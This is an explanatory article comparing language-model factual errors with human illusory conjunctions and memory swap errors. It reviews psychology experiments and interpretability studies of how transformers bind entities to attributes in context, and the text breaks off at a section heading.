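# Are the factual errors of language models binding failures, like illusory conjunctions?

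## What is a binding failure, and when would a factual error count as one?

A binding failure is an error in which a person or a neural network has the right pieces of information but joins them wrongly. Psychologists know it best from vision, where someone who glimpses a green square and a red circle may report a red square. They call this mistake an illusory conjunction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that look similar. They make false claims fluently and with no sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucination or confabulation, and sometimes the false detail is true of someone or something else. For example, a model may credit a chemist with a colleague's prize or attribute a novel to the wrong author.

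*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) records such an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. Karpathy and Krizhevsky are *entities*, things that facts are about. The paper is an *attribute*, something that a fact assigns to an entity. *Binding* means representing which attribute belongs to which entity.

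That false sentence could have several different causes. The model may have linked the paper to Krizhevsky, but the link failed during a question about someone in the same field, which would be a binding failure. It may have guessed, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the title is well known in that field. It may never have learned the title of anything Karpathy wrote, so it had no correct title to retrieve. Or it may have learned one, but the more famous title overrode it. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a similar error with names, in which the prompt fits Elon Ganor, a little-known entrepreneur, and the model continues with Elon Musk.

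Lindsey and colleagues favour the explanation that the model guessed. Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku they found features that promote a refusal to answer by default, and others that respond to familiar names and switch the refusal off. Karpathy's name weakly activated the familiar-name features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This explains why the model didn't refuse but not why it gave this particular title, so a binding failure is still possible.

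### The binding problem

Imagine a network with one unit for red, one for green, one for apple and one for pear. A red apple activates two of them. A red apple next to a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple next to a red pear. If each feature is a vector and the network adds up whatever is active, the two scenes give the same total:

red + apple + green + pear = green + apple + red + pear

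It is impossible to tell from this total alone which colour went with which fruit. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) use this example in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* to illustrate what theorists call the superposition catastrophe. They trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1961.

A network could avoid mixing up features by having a separate unit for every combination. Ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 units instead of 20, and each further property would multiply that number. Such a network would also generalise badly. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) points out that a system with separate features for position can represent where a new shape is as soon as it appears, because the position features already exist. Reusable features are therefore useful, but they bring the risk of being mixed up. Campbell, Rane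 and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that binding errors are a sign that a model has reusable features.

On the standard account, which goes back to the psychologist Anne Treisman, people reduce the risk of combining features wrongly by attending to objects one at a time. Scholte and de Haan argued in 2025 that human vision has no binding problem, partly because visual neurons tend to respond to several features jointly. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with cases in which people systematically bind the wrong features. In one display, colour and direction of motion are paired one way in the middle dots and the opposite way in the dots at the edge. Observers who look near the middle see the edge dots with the middle's pairing.

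### What happens to a fact inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a part called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their results to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer *l* is

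h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*)

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP. From the final vector at the last position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

A fact can enter this process in two ways. In the prompt "Anna lives in Lisbon. Ben lives in Oslo. Anna lives in", the answer is an *in-context fact*. The prompt contains it, and attention has to retrieve it from the right sentence. The prompt "Marie Curie's birthplace is" doesn't contain the answer, which is a *stored fact* that the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer does.

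In a transformer, Lisbon and Oslo start out in different streams because they have separate token positions. The network with the apple and the pear had no such separation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares each stream to an addressable memory that attention can read from and write to. Binding in the prompt is then largely a matter of reading from the right address. Stored facts don't have separate positions in the text, and the model uses the same weights for Curie as for everyone else.

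Researchers can examine a model's internal workings with two methods. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for a given input. The common linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and converts the result into a probability. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use *activation patching*. They run the model on two prompts, copy the activations at one place in the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. If activations from a prompt in which Anna lives in Oslo change the answer from "Lisbon" to "Oslo", the activations at that place carry information that the answer depends on.

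### Three conditions for misbinding

A wrong answer is a *misbinding* if the model represents an attribute, the attribute belongs to one entity, and the model assigns it to another because the link between them failed. To support that diagnosis, the evidence has to meet three conditions:

1. The wrong attribute belongs to another entity, which is active in the model at the time or resembles the entity in question.
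2. The model also represents the correct attribute.
3. Wrong answers borrow from such entities more often than plausible guessing would.

Only a collection of errors can meet the condition about guessing, so we cannot identify a misbinding from the Karpathy answer alone.

A model's output can show a *borrowed answer*, which is a wrong answer that is true of some other specified entity. Researchers need to specify the entity because almost any plausible wrong answer is true of someone. If a model wrongly says that a French chemist was born in Lyon, its answer is true of many other French people, some of them chemists, so the match reveals little about where the error came from.

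Binding failures are easy to specify for images. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed image-reading models 524 pictures, each with three to six things of the same kind in order, and asked questions such as what colour the leftmost car is. They counted a wrong answer as a misbinding if another car in the group had that colour, and as an "out-of-set hallucination" if none did. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly distinguishes reports of absent objects from attributes assigned to the wrong object. Both classifications are based on the models' outputs, so Xu and colleagues' "misbinding" includes guesses that happen to match another object in the group.

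Xu and colleagues found that about 80% of the borrowed answers came from the item right next to the target, which they take as evidence against uniform guessing. But roughly three quarters of their groups contain only three items, so a model that picked evenly among the other items would still choose a neighbour about 60% of the time. Only the excess over 60% is evidence of some interaction between neighbours. Xu and colleagues also ran follow-up tests in which they cropped the pictures and reworded the questions, but they say these tests do not establish an internal causal mechanism.

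The guessing baseline is harder to set for stored facts, because guesses favour common answers. One way to estimate it is to test a model on names it doesn't know. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside its usual role as an assistant, and it supplied pickleball. The model had no information about a Michael Batkin that it could have confused with someone else's. If questions about unknown French chemists produce "Lyon" as often as questions about known ones, guessing is enough to explain how often that answer appears, without any misbinding.

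Testing whether the model still represents the correct attribute takes a different method. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that assign one word to KEY1 and, after a stretch of filler, another word to KEY2, and then ask for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, when Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, chose the wrong word from the list of candidates, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The right word was therefore often still present in the model's activations. The result is weaker evidence that the word was still linked to KEY1, because with only two assigned words, a probe could also score well by detecting whichever one the model did not choose.

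For stored facts, researchers can test for the correct attribute without access to the model's internals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it.

### Perceptual and conceptual binding

The comparison with illusory conjunctions fits some kinds of fact better than others. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, distinguish *perceptual binding*, which combines features of the raw input into a coherent concept, from *conceptual binding*, which joins long-term knowledge about one entity. In their view, transformers are good at perceptual binding, such as assembling a name from word fragments, but struggle with conceptual binding. Their main example is the reversal curse. A model that has learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary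 Stone often cannot name Mary Stone's husband. Wang and Sun conjecture that the model fails to connect its representation of Mary Stone as an answer with its representation of her as the subject of a question. That would be a binding failure, but unlike an illusory conjunction, it need not involve assigning one person's spouse to another.

Illusory conjunctions are perceptual, so facts in a prompt are a somewhat awkward fit, and Greff and colleagues class the binding of variables in language as a cognitive problem rather than a perceptual one. Still, a prompt about Anna and Ben resembles a glimpsed display in the ways that matter most for the analogy, because both pairs are present at once, the pairings are new, and the experimenter knows exactly what the model received. None of this holds for a question about a stored fact. The model learned the pairing over many passages, along with everything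 else it learned. If the question names one chemist and the answer gives a colleague's prize, researchers must separately show that the colleague was active in the model at all. The human analogy is therefore closer for facts in the prompt, and an error about stored facts needs more evidence before it can be called a misbinding.

### What the binding account predicts

If bindings compete for shared features, errors should increase with *load*, the number of items or bindings the model must handle at once. Campbell and colleagues add that the risk depends on which features the items share as well as their number. In a prompt, load is easy to vary by adding people and cities, but for stored facts it is less clear what to count. A request for ten chemists with their prizes and years involves much more load than a question about one chemist, so the binding account predicts more swaps in the list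 than in ten separate questions.

Binding errors should also be more common between similar entities. When the entities are in the prompt, this follows from their shared features. For stored facts, Wang and Sun trace it to training. When one training step involves two concepts, such as two people with similar names, the update to each includes part of the update for the other, in proportion to how much their internal activations overlap. Similarity is an unreliable test, though, because guessing also produces errors between similar entities. For example, any sensible guess at a chemist's prize will be a prize that chemists win. Similarity is more informative when it has no bearing on the fact. The spelling of a surname is almost unrelated to which prizes a person wins, so if a model gives a chemist the prize of someone with a similar surname more often than the prizes of equally eminent chemists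 with other names, interference becomes a better explanation than guessing.

The last prediction is that the model retains the correct attribute after a misbinding. It should be possible to recover the attribute with a probe, by rewording the question, or by removing the competing entity from the prompt. None of these will help if the model never learned the fact. Recovery does not rule out a bias towards famous names, which can also leave the correct fact intact. The direction of the errors may be more informative. Fame should shift answers from the obscure entity towards the well-known one, as with Ganor and Musk. It would be hard to explain by fame why two equally prominent people swap attributes in both directions.

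## What do illusory conjunctions and memory swaps look like in people?

Feature integration theory, the standard account of illusory conjunctions, holds that people avoid them by attending to objects one at a time. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that vision registers each kind of simple feature, such as colour or orientation, separately and across the whole scene at once. Attention then joins the features at one location into an object. When people cannot attend to every object, because the display is too brief or another task occupies them, features of different objects can combine at random. Prior knowledge limits these errors. Treisman and Gelade remark that even someone attending elsewhere is unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky.

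Much of their evidence came from search times. Six people looked for a target among up to 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, only its combination of colour and shape distinguished it from the other letters. Search times then rose as though people checked the letters one by one, at about 60 milliseconds each. When the target had a feature that no other letter had, such as being blue, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

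People can also detect a feature without knowing where it is, as Treisman reports in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. Participants briefly saw a grid of red Os and blue Xs that included either an orange letter or an H. Even when they misplaced this target by more than one square, they correctly said which of the two it was around 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Coloured letters between digits

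In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tested whether people combine features wrongly when their attention is overloaded. They showed participants a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end, for about 200 milliseconds. The letters were chosen from T, S, N, O and X, and the colours from blue, brown, green, pink and yellow. Participants had to report the digits first, which kept them from concentrating on any one letter. They then named the coloured letters they were confident they had seen.

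Smith (1998), in *The Priming of Visual Feature Integration and Illusory Conjunctions*, uses a display of a green T, a blue S and a yellow X to explain how answers are scored. The answer "blue T" is a conjunction error, because both features were present but in different letters. "Brown T" is a feature error, because nothing in the display was brown. According to Treisman, participants reported illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported correct combinations.

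### Why conjunction errors need a baseline

A conjunction error does not by itself show that binding failed. Someone who reports a blue T when the T was green may have misperceived the green as blue, or missed the colour and guessed. Misperceptions and guesses should also produce reports of colours that were not in the display, so the rate of these feature errors can be used to estimate how often people misperceive or guess.

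With five possible colours and three differently coloured letters, a wrong colour chosen at random is equally likely to come from another letter or from outside the display. The same is true of a wrong letter. If binding never failed, conjunction errors should be about as common as feature errors, but Treisman and Schmidt found significantly more conjunction errors.

The correction depends on how many features are on offer. If wrong guesses spread evenly over the possible answers, then

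binding failures ≈ conjunction errors − feature errors × (features of other items ÷ features absent from the display)

Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991), in *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions*, used four colours and displays with one target letter and one distractor. Each display contained one wrong colour and lacked the other two, so guessing should produce half as many conjunction errors (reporting the distractor's colour) as feature errors (reporting an absent colour). In their worked example, a participant makes 20 conjunction errors and 10 feature errors in 100 trials. Guessing explains 5 of the conjunction errors, and the other 15 count as binding failures.

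The correction can be large. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes a version of Treisman and Schmidt's experiment in which people looked for a particular coloured letter, such as a red N. They wrongly reported seeing it 35% of the time when the display had a green N and a red X, and 22% of the time when it had a green N but nothing red. Nearly two thirds of the apparent binding failures would therefore probably have occurred without any misbinding. A researcher who counted every borrowed answer from a language model as a misbinding could overstate the number of misbindings by as much.

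Even the remaining 13 percentage points might arise because people say yes whenever they notice enough of the target's features, without perceiving a red N. A display with a green N and a red X, for example, contains both features. Treisman and Schmidt addressed this with a matching task, in which people saw five coloured letters and judged whether any two were identical in both colour and shape. The number of ways to recombine the features into a false match predicted the errors, independently of how many features matched overall.

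### Was divided attention the cause?

Treisman and Schmidt also ran an experiment without digits, in which a cue told participants in advance which object to report. Conjunction errors fell below the baseline, as expected if attention binds features. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that the two conditions differed in more than attention. Participants given the cue knew where to look, saw the display for a different length of time, and could report the object immediately instead of reporting digits first.

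According to Smith, the average exposure was 89 milliseconds with the advance cue and 199 milliseconds with the digits, because the experimenters adjusted the time to equalise the number of correct answers. If that number is fixed, more feature errors means fewer conjunction errors. The shorter exposure could therefore have reduced conjunction errors by increasing feature errors, even if attention made no difference to binding.

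Navon and Ehrlich removed these differences in an experiment where people searched for a probe among three items, with or without a second task of comparing two digits. Conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors by a similar margin in both conditions. Navon and Ehrlich argue that this margin has nothing to do with feature integration. A recombined probe matches the display on both of its features, while a probe with an absent feature matches on only one, so anyone with incomplete information should find the recombined probe harder to reject.

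In *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, Henderson and McClelland (2020) tested the role of the digits and of report order separately. Their displays had two digits and two coloured letters, with the letters on opposite sides of the centre. Participants reported the identity and colour of one letter and ignored the other. The percentages below are conjunction errors minus half the colour errors, to correct for guessing.

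| What participants did | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Reported the digits, then the letter | 5.1% |
| Ignored the digits and reported the letter | −0.9% |
| Reported the letter, then the digits | 1.4% |
| Learned the order after the display: digits first | 8.6% |
| Learned the order after the display: letter first | 5.4% |

The last two rows give the best evidence against the objection about report timing. In both cases, participants gave the digits priority because they usually had to report them first and did not learn the order until the display had gone. Reporting the letter first reduced the effect but did not remove it, so forgetting during the digit report cannot explain all of it. The comparison with ignored digits is less conclusive because participants in that experiment saw fainter letters for about half as long, which Henderson and McClelland acknowledge may have mattered. The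 rate below zero also shows that the correction can subtract too much. The two letters always had different colours, so anyone who noticed the distractor's colour could rule it out when guessing.

Henderson and McClelland's results also count against part of feature integration theory. If features mix within a spotlight of attention, one letter should take another's colour only when both are inside it. They found that errors became more common when the target was just inside the position of a digit, but the position of the other letter made no difference. They suggest that attending to a digit interferes with the perception of letters on its inner side, so that those letters can be seen in colours from elsewhere. On this view binding does fail, but people can normally bind a few well-separated objects at once.

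### Peripheral vision and task difficulty

In many experiments the letters are close together and away from the centre of gaze, where neighbouring shapes interfere with one another, an effect called crowding. Henderson and McClelland think crowding explains most or all illusory conjunctions between close neighbours. It would also explain a result that is hard to reconcile with feature integration theory. Smith describes an experiment by Prinzmetal and colleagues in which people saw letters that were, on average, 6.7 degrees from where they were looking. The letters were visible for 1.5 seconds, long enough to attend to each one, but conjunction errors still exceeded the baseline.

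Treisman and Schmidt's letters were at the centre of gaze, so peripheral vision cannot be the whole explanation. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that identifying the digits and the letters together is too complex a task. Rosenholtz also cautions against giving the errors much weight, because the experimenters chose the display time to set the difficulty. Illusory conjunctions occur when the task is hard enough that people make errors but not so hard that they just guess.

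This is a good reason not to treat one trial in three as a natural rate of binding failure, or to compare it with the error rate of a language model. It is a weaker objection to the existence of binding failures, because crowding and complexity would explain why features end up in the wrong combinations, and both are compatible with conjunction errors outnumbering feature errors. Smith also notes that people with damage to the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, can experience frequent illusory conjunctions in ordinary viewing, outside the laboratory.

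### Distance and similarity

Most studies find more illusory conjunctions between neighbouring items than between distant ones, though Treisman and Schmidt found no such effect. Ivry and Prinzmetal suggest that the results differ because distance matters less when people spread their attention over the whole display. People also mix up items that appear close together in time. When they look for a red digit in a rapid stream of grey ones, they often report a digit that came just before or after it, according to *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*.

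The findings on similarity also seem to conflict. Treisman found no effect, since people gave a large triangle the blue of a small outlined circle as often as the blue of another large triangle. Ivry and Prinzmetal found a clear effect. After correction for guessing, participants gave the target the distractor's colour on 14.6% of trials when the two colours were similar, such as green and blue, and on 8.1% when they were not. For letter shapes the rates were 10.0% and 3.9%.

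Treisman and Schmidt varied how similar the objects were in other features, such as shape and size, while Ivry and Prinzmetal varied how similar the exchanged features were. So the human evidence only partly supports the prediction that similar entities are easier to confuse. If language models behaved the same way, they would swap the birthplaces of two people born in similar places more readily than those of two people who merely shared a profession.

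Similar colours are also easier to mistake for one another. A briefly glimpsed green letter is more likely to look blue than red, even if nothing else in the display is blue. If a letter next to it is blue, the same mistake counts as a conjunction error.

### Swap errors in working memory

Some conjunction errors may arise only in memory, after the display has vanished. Treisman and Gelade suggested that features joined by attention could separate again as memory decays. Smith cites an example from Virzi and Egeth, in which people who had seen the word "brown" in red ink and the word "heavy" in green ink sometimes reported "heavy" in brown ink. Nothing in the display was brown, and the colour came from the meaning of a word, so vision alone could not have produced the error.

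Researchers study such errors more directly by showing several items, removing them, and asking for a feature of one, for instance the colour of the square that was on the left. Participants choose from a continuous range, such as a colour wheel, so researchers can measure how far each answer is from the correct one. Some answers cluster around the colours of the other squares. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention* links these swap errors, also called misbinding errors, to illusory conjunctions.

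In 2009 Bays, Catalao and Husain proposed a way to estimate how common swaps are. Their model treats the answers as a mixture of three kinds:

p(answer) = (1 − β − γ) × f(answer − target) + (β ÷ m) × Σ f(answer − other item) + γ ÷ 2π

Here f is a bell-shaped curve around an item's true colour, m is the number of other items, and the sum runs over them. β is the share of swaps and γ the share of random guesses, which spread evenly around the wheel. The guessing term accounts for answers that land near another item's colour by chance, as feature errors do for coloured letters. Across studies, estimates of the share of errors that are swaps range from none to about 30% at high load.

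β measures where the answers fall and leaves open why they fall there. Suppose someone is asked about the left square and gives the red of the right one. There are at least four possibilities:

- They remember both colours but have attached red to the left.
- They remember both colours, have lost track of which went where, and pick one.
- They never took in the colour of the left square and offer the only colour they remember.
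- They remember each colour with its position, but imprecisely enough that the right square seems the better match for "left".

In the third case, the correct attribute is missing from memory, so the answer is an informed guess, not a misbinding. Pratte argued in 2019 that swaps in spatial working memory are guesses. McMaster and colleagues defended the fourth explanation in 2022, arguing that swaps come from imprecise memory for the feature used as the cue. This explanation predicts that people will mostly confuse items with similar cues, such as neighbouring positions. For a stored fact, the cue would be a name, and the equivalent error would be retrieving the fact that belongs to a similar name.

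Asking people to report every item can help to separate guesses from wrong bindings. People tend to start with what they know best, so guesses should be concentrated in the later, less confident answers. *The eye that binds* describes an experiment in which participants reported the identities and colours of two letters. They usually started with the left letter and were more accurate and more confident about it, but they also made more conjunction errors about it. If those errors were guesses, they should have been more common for the right letter. The letters had only just disappeared when participants reported them, so the result may not extend to longer delays.

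### Recombined words and faces

Long-term memory is a closer parallel for stored facts, because the person learned the material earlier and no longer has it in view. Someone who has studied the words "sunflower" and "moonlight" may later claim to have studied "sunlight". Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran studied these memory conjunction errors in 1992 with words and faces. Participants studied a set of items and then judged whether they had seen each test item before. The test items were either old, new, recombined from parts of two studied items, or made from one studied part and one new part.

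The items with one new part provide a baseline, much as feature errors do in vision, because people might say "old" to anything with a familiar part. Participants accepted the recombined items more often, which shows that they remembered the parts better than how the parts went together. Attention also seems to matter. In a 1994 study by Reinitz, Morrissey and Demb, participants who had to divide their attention while studying faces later accepted recombined faces about as often as faces they had seen. They had apparently learned the features but not which features went together.

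A simpler interpretation is that an item with two familiar parts feels more familiar than an item with one. A person who recognises "sun" and "light" and remembers nothing that contradicts "sunlight" may accept it without having joined the two in memory. That person would have failed to retrieve the correct combination, but need not have stored a wrong one.

These participants also had a different task: they accepted or rejected combinations that the experimenter had made, whereas the people who saw coloured letters produced the wrong combinations themselves. A language model that credits a chemist with a colleague's prize produces its own error too, so in this respect it is more like the people in the letter experiments.

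### Signatures of a binding failure

The minimum evidence for a binding failure is that people report other items' features more often than absent ones. The evidence is stronger when they perceive the features almost perfectly and still combine them wrongly. Ivry and Prinzmetal made colours easier to see by showing five letters in two colours and dropping the digit task. Participants then named an absent colour on fewer than 1% of trials, but after correction they still gave the target the other letters' colour on 22% to 26%, so misperception can explain very little of this error. Ivry and Prinzmetal point out that participants could still have made informed guesses, because someone who missed the target's colour would know which two colours were in the display and could pick between them.

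A better test changes the relationship between two objects while keeping the features the same. Prinzmetal showed people two rows of circles, with a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another, and asked whether there was a plus sign. The two lines were always the same distance apart, but they were sometimes in the same row and sometimes in different rows. Participants reported a plus that wasn't there on 22% of trials when the lines shared a row and on 15% when they didn't. When both lines pointed the same way and so could not form a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%, too close to count as a difference.

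Someone who noticed both lines and just guessed "plus" would have had the same reason to guess it in either arrangement, so the extra errors within a row suggest that participants actually saw the lines combined. Five of the twelve participants said, without being asked, that they had sometimes seen more pluses or lines than they had been told to expect.

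## How does a language model track which attribute belongs to which entity in its prompt?

A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" should answer "Ann". "Pete" is also a name in the prompt, so recognising the names and foods isn't enough to choose between them. Separate token positions keep the words from blending, but they don't show which name goes with which food. The model has to record each pairing as it reads and use that record to answer the question.

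Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, which limits how the model can match attributes to entities. The residual stream at "pie" can therefore contain information about Ann, but the stream at "Ann" can't contain information about pie, because "pie" comes later.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute a matching abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. The tag is a vector, and the model adds it to the vector for the content of the word. For the second pair in the example, this gives

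activations at "Ann" = f(Ann) + b(2)

activations at "pie" = g(pie) + c(2)

where f and g represent the content, and b(2) and c(2) are the entity and attribute versions of tag 2. "Pete" and "jam" carry the two versions of tag 1. To answer the question, the model finds the tag on "pie" and looks for the name with the matching tag.

If content and tag are separate, it should be possible to change one and keep the other. Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. A typical prompt placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. When they replaced the activations for one person's country with those for a country in a different prompt, the model answered as though that person lived in the new country. Its answer about the other person didn't change.

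To swap the tags, they first estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 2. They averaged activations over 500 samples, which cancelled out the particular names and countries and left only the general difference between first and second pairs. They then added this difference to one pair's activations and subtracted it from the other's, which changed the countries' tags but left the countries in place.

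| Tags swapped | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers because each person's tag matched the right country again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The method also worked on questions like "Who loves pie?". When the prompt gave people's hobbies and the question asked who had a particular one, swapping one set of tags cut accuracy from 100% to 3% or less.

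In these runs the model still represented both countries, but it assigned each person the other's country. This is a misbinding that the experimenters caused. It shows that a model can link attributes to the wrong entities while still representing the attributes themselves, but it doesn't show how often this happens without intervention.

How well the tags work also depends on how far apart they are. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs tags that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, as if the model were choosing between the two attributes at random. Tags that were far apart worked well, even in combinations they had made up. The tags carry over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where chance is 33%, tags measured on sentences about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for tags measured on the capitals task itself.

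Feng and Steinhardt report one exception, a multiple-choice task in which the model must remember which letter stands for "Positive" and which for "Negative". They tested Tulu-13B on pairs of prompts that assigned the letters in opposite ways. Copying the activations at the end of each option, at the fragment "ative" and the space after it, from one prompt to the other was almost enough to reverse the model's choice of letter. Both prompts had the same text at those positions and listed the options in the same order, so a content vector plus an order tag would have been identical in both. The model must have stored the letter itself in the option's activations, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

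### Order, word and pointer

Because the tags come from averages over many prompts, they can only capture what all first pairs have in common and what all second pairs have in common. In effect, they number the pairs. Once the model has numbered a pair as second, the pair keeps that number when researchers move its activations to different token positions. This is consistent with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results, that such moves hardly changed the answers.

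With two pairs, numbering is enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three items, and found that models combine three mechanisms:

- The *positional mechanism* uses order. The model determines that "pie" is in the second group and retrieves the name from the second group.
- The *lexical mechanism* uses the word in the question. For "What does Ann love?", the model looks for the group that contains "Ann" and retrieves the food there.
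- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the answer. The pointer originates at the word "Ann", and attention can later use it to find that word again.

The lexical mechanism resembles direct binding, since it needs information about "Ann" at the position of "pie". It cannot answer "Who loves pie?", because "Ann" comes before "pie" and its stream contains nothing about the food. For that question the model needs the pointer, and the process runs roughly as follows:

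1. At "Ann", the model forms a pointer to that word.
2. At "pie", attention copies the pointer from "Ann".
3. When "pie" appears again in the question, attention goes back to the first "pie" and fetches the pointer.
4. The last position in the prompt collects the pointer from the question, along with the information that the group is the second one.
5. Attention follows these signals to "Ann", and the model outputs the name.

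Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention between specific positions. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when they stopped the last position from attending to the key word in the question, and to 8% when they also blocked the token after the key word. For questions whose answer comes before the key word, accuracy fell to 6% when they stopped the key word from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it. For questions whose answer comes later, accuracy was still 90% when the key word could not attend to any item in the list. This fits the difference between the mechanisms, because the model can search with a word it has just read but has to get a pointer from another position.

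### Separating the three mechanisms

In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which they lead to different answers. One prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Tim loves. The other is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on both prompts and copied the residual stream at the last position from the Ann prompt into the Tim prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

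| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Resulting answer to the Tim question |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The group containing "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |
| No effect | – | Tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied activations might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. So the researchers changed Ann's food to cod, which doesn't appear in the Tim prompt. If the activations contained the answer, the model would output "cod", whereas a pointer would have no match in that prompt. The model output "cod" when they copied the activations one layer later than usual, but not when they copied them at the usual layer, so the activations there held a pointer.

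With 20 groups, order alone determined the answer when the copied activations specified a group at the beginning or end of the list. When they specified a group in the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of answers. The other two mechanisms then had more influence, mainly the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item in its group, as in "Who loves pie?", and mainly the lexical mechanism when it was the last. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms were items from groups near the specified one, and such answers became rarer with distance from it.

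Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = w_pos × N(*i*; P, σ) + w_lex × [*i* = L] + w_ref × [*i* = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals specify. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each support exactly one group. N is a bell curve around P, so the positional signal also gives some support to neighbouring groups. Its width σ is greatest when P is towards the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with position.

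The formula's predictions matched the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 95% agreement. A version that used only an exact positional signal reached 44%, less than the 50% from treating all groups as equally likely. These figures measure how closely the formula's probability distribution matches the model's, not how often the model answers correctly.

The 20% figure comes from runs in which the researchers made the mechanisms point to different answers, so it doesn't measure accuracy either. In another test, they made the positional signal agree with either the reflexive or the lexical one, and the model consistently gave the answer those two signals shared. A model can therefore answer well with an imprecise positional signal, as long as the other signals are precise.

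### Order and word inside attention

In attention, the position that needs information produces a query vector, and each earlier position produces a key vector. The dot product of the two determines how much attention the earlier position gets, but it is a single number, so we can't tell from it why the key matched. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the reasons for a match.

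They used lists of nine objects in boxes, with questions such as "Which box is the jam in?". To isolate order, they compared keys from the box whose place in the list matches the queried object with keys from the other boxes:

ΔC = average(q kᵀ, order matches) − average(q kᵀ, order differs)

Here q is the query and k is the key. Anything unrelated to order should cancel, and the main directions of the remaining matrix show where queries and keys encode order. To isolate the word, the researchers used copies of each prompt that replaced the jam with another object, such as a pen.

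In Llama 3.1-8B, information about order took up two or three dimensions, and information about the word took up nine or ten. When Lee and colleagues exchanged one of these components between the keys of the correct box and another box, some of the attention moved to the other box, and when they exchanged both, most of it moved. Exchanging components along random directions had a negligible effect. The positional and lexical mechanisms are therefore physically distinct in the attention heads that retrieve the answer, and researchers can change each one separately.

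A box's score is the sum of an order part, a word part and a remainder that neither explains. In one example, an attention head wrongly raised Box B's score because of its order and Box A's score because of its word. Such errors are easy to miss in the final attention weights, which exaggerate the lead of the highest score. They could be the start of a mix-up that usually doesn't happen because the correct box still scores higher. However, the method only finds components that researchers think to look for, and the unexplained remainder may contain others.

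### Several facts about each person

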